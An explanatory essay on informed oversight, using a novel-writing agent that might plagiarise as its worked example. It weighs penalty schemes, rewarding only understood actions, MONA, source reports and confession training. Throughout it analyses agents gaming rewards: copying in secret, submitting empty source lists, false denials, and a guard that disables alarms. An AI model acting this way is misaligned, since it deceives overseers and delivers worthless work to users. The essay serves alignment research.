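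An honest agent may also produce work that resembles a book it has never read, so Saunders expects it to prefer writing about an obscure blog post to writing about Shakespeare. Suppose an analysis of Shakespeare is worth 0.8 but has a 30% chance of closely resembling an existing book, and an analysis of the blog post is worth 0.6 with a 1% chance. Under the penalty of 1,000, work that resembles a book loses 1 on average. Even if the agent copies nothing, the Shakespeare analysis then earns about 0.5 on average and the blog post analysis about 0.59.

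One commenter suggested that if the agent expected the overseer to mistake its original book for a rare kind of plagiarism, it might do best to commit "the most obvious plagiarism ever", since the penalty for an easily caught copy is smaller. A reply argued that the method at least fails safely here, because the agent would always prefer doing nothing, and obvious plagiarism is a much less serious problem than plagiarism that nobody notices.

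One proposed repair is to choose in advance a set of works that clearly should be allowed, and punish only works that give more grounds for suspicion than the average member of that set. An analysis of Shakespeare could then resemble other books as much as honest analyses of Shakespeare usually do. However, a badly chosen set could let real copying through. Another repair is to count a resemblance as plagiarism only if the agent's memory shows that it used the book. But if the overseer can see every book the agent consulted, she can read those books and doesn't need random checks or huge penalties.

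### Rewarding only what the overseer understands

Wei Dai suggested to Christiano that the overseer should instead give a low rating to an agent's proposed action if the overseer can't understand the rationale. Dai used "understand" to mean only that the overseer can see for itself that the action is good, even if it can't say why.

It isn't obvious how this rule applies to the copied novel. The reader can see that the plot is sound and the prose is good. If that counts as understanding why the novel deserves a high score, the copy passes. If she must also see that the novel is original, hardly any novel passes, and the agent does best by writing the plain office story, worth 5 out of 10.

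Christiano raised the same difficulty in general terms. We can't neatly sort actions by whether we understand their consequences, because in practice any action may have many that we understand and many that we don't. Nor can we rule out that an action has consequences we don't understand.

Dai then proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea itself. This works badly for the novel because a reader who had written the text herself would know whether she had copied it. Imagining herself as the author therefore doesn't help her tell whether the agent copied it.

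Christiano's main reply was that an agent trained under Dai's rule would be less useful than its rivals, because it could never take an action whose good results are very hard to explain. He thinks people rely heavily on patterns they can't easily explain when they act intelligently. He has also given the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. If people always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up a large part of what the system could do for them.

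This could make the network guard less effective. Suppose it has learned from past traffic to block certain patterns, which stops 95% of attacks, but its owner can't see why the patterns matter. If she rewards only defences she understands, the guard has no reason to use what it has learned and might stop only 80% (both figures are invented). A competitor who rewards results gets a better guard, but would also reward a guard that disabled the alarms, so the competitor's approach is unsafe in the way Christiano wanted informed oversight to prevent.

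Dai accepted that the rule would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but he had expected this loss to be temporary because iterated amplification would later produce a more capable overseer that understood more. Christiano doubted that this would solve the problem. He thought that by the time the overseer understood the first action, the agent would also be more capable and would have found other actions that worked for reasons even harder to discover.

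The reply is weaker for plagiarism than for network security, because much of the less careful publisher's apparent advantage would come from copies. Its novels would score 8 or 9 instead of 5, but if they were disguised versions of old books, its users would be getting nothing of value. The careful publisher's real loss is the original work it rejects because it cannot confirm that the work is original. How much that loss matters depends on how much better the agent's ambitious novels are than the office story.

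MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a modern method similar to Dai's rule for training agents that act in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step because it led to a high score later, even if the overseer saw no sense in it. MONA trains the agent on each step's immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. *MONA* (2025) argues that the agent will then probably learn to influence the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer, even if it understands other strategies. David Lindner says in an interview about MONA on the podcast AXRP (2025) that if the oversight mechanism doesn't understand how a plan cheats, training by default doesn't incentivize the plan.

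MONA could help if the agent looks for a novel to copy in a library. Under ordinary training, the final score would reinforce the step of opening a forgotten lighthouse novel. Under MONA, that step would earn only what the reader thought of it at the time, and if she could see which book the agent had opened, she would know where to check for copying. But an agent that copies from memory may produce the whole novel in a single step. *MONA* reduces multi-step cheating but leaves single-step cheating, which it regards as easier to address. In the plagiarism example, single-step cheating is hard to address because the reader approves of the text as soon as she sees it.

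### Asking for a list of sources

Dai also asked why the agent couldn't explain its action to give the overseer a hint. Even if the agent could offer an explanation, Christiano didn't think that rewarding it for convincing the overseer would clearly encourage the right behaviour. In 2016 he suggested training the agent to produce a report alongside its work and rewarding it for how informative the report is. Taylor and colleagues describe how this would apply to the novel. The report would list the literary works that the story refers to or copies from, and the designers would want a full list even when it lowers the story's score.

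The difficulty is in getting the agent to write a full list. Suppose again that an undetected copy earns 0.9, an honest novel earns 0.6, and a copy earns 0 once the reader knows its source. The reader adds a bonus for naming a source that she can confirm. If we ignore the small chance that she finds the source unaided, the agent faces these rewards:

| Bonus for naming the source | Copy, source left out | Copy, source named | Honest novel | What earns most |
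| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | Copying in secret |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Copying in secret |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | Copying openly |

No bonus for disclosure makes writing an original novel the agent's best choice. The agent won't name its source unless the bonus exceeds 0.9, and above that an openly copied novel earns more than an original one. A comment on jessicat's page makes the general point that if the same agent chooses the action and collects a reward for information, it will choose actions that are rich in information. For example, a novel assembled from forty forgotten books has much more to disclose than an original one.

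The reader could try to avoid disadvantaging original work by also giving the bonus to agents that truthfully report having no sources. But she can't confirm that such a report is true, so an agent that copied could hand in an empty list and get the same bonus.

Taylor and colleagues raise the further difficulty that nobody knows, in general, what a report should contain. A list of books exposes plagiarism but not a message hidden in the text, let alone an offence that the designers never considered.

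OpenAI has tested a version of this idea that rewards honesty separately from the answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a "confession" after its main answer. The confession is judged only on honesty, and nothing in it lowers the reward for the answer. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where callers can turn themselves in, collect the reward for doing so and keep what they gained from the misbehaviour.

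In OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and hid it in only 4.4% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. The confessions became more accurate during training even while the main answers became better at fooling a weak judge. These are OpenAI's own results, but the developer abhishuoza reproduced the main effect in a limited form with a much smaller model. Both found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work, so an agent that doesn't recognize that its novel comes from a book can't confess to copying it.

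Confessions would remove the novelist's reason to hide a source, but copying would still earn more, since a copy would get 0.9 and an honest novel 0.6, each with the confession's reward on top. The user would at least find out which novels to throw away. The reader could not use the confessions to lower the scores, however, because then the agent would again lose by confessing. The incentive to name the source could also be weak, because the judge of the confession is no more likely than the reader to find the copied book, and a false denial would almost always succeed.

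Saunders proposed a different amendment, in which the overseer remembers every explanation it has received and rewards only new information. It scores each work using all earlier explanations, but before reading the one attached. Suppose the agent copies the lighthouse novel and gives its title in the explanation. The reader gives the copy 0.9 because she hasn't yet seen the title, then adds a bonus of, say, 1 for a title she didn't know. If the agent submits the same copy again, she recognises it and gives 0 for both the copy and the explanation.

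Confessing is now the agent's best move, since it earns 1.9 instead of 0.9. The agent doesn't withhold the title so that it can copy the book again later, because each work is a separate training episode and the agent gains nothing in one episode from what happens in another. Once the agent has named a book in one attempt, it no longer benefits from copying that book in any later attempt, whether or not it names the source.

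But the library has 10 million books, and learning the title of one copied book doesn't help the overseer predict which book the agent will copy next. Each confessed copy of a new book earns a reward of 1.9, compared with 0.6 for an honest novel, so training would favour copying until the agent ran out of books. An agent that copies from memory and has memorised only a few hundred novels might run out quickly, but for one that can use the library it could take millions of confessions.

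Saunders proposes requiring explanations that cover a whole class of actions. For example, the agent might reveal that it takes its plots from out-of-print novels of the 1930s. The overseer could then check those novels first, or look for traces in the agent's computation that accompany copying. Saunders acknowledges that such explanations are much harder to learn, because the agent is rewarded only once for each type and the explanation has to be good enough to generalise.

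An agent may also be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it well. In the meantime it would be copying and the overseer would have no way to notice. Saunders hopes that if every trick can eventually be explained, the agent will become trustworthy in the limit. The amendment doesn't help with tricks that have no general explanation, and an agent that copies a different kind of book in a different way each time may have nothing more general to reveal than the title of the next book.
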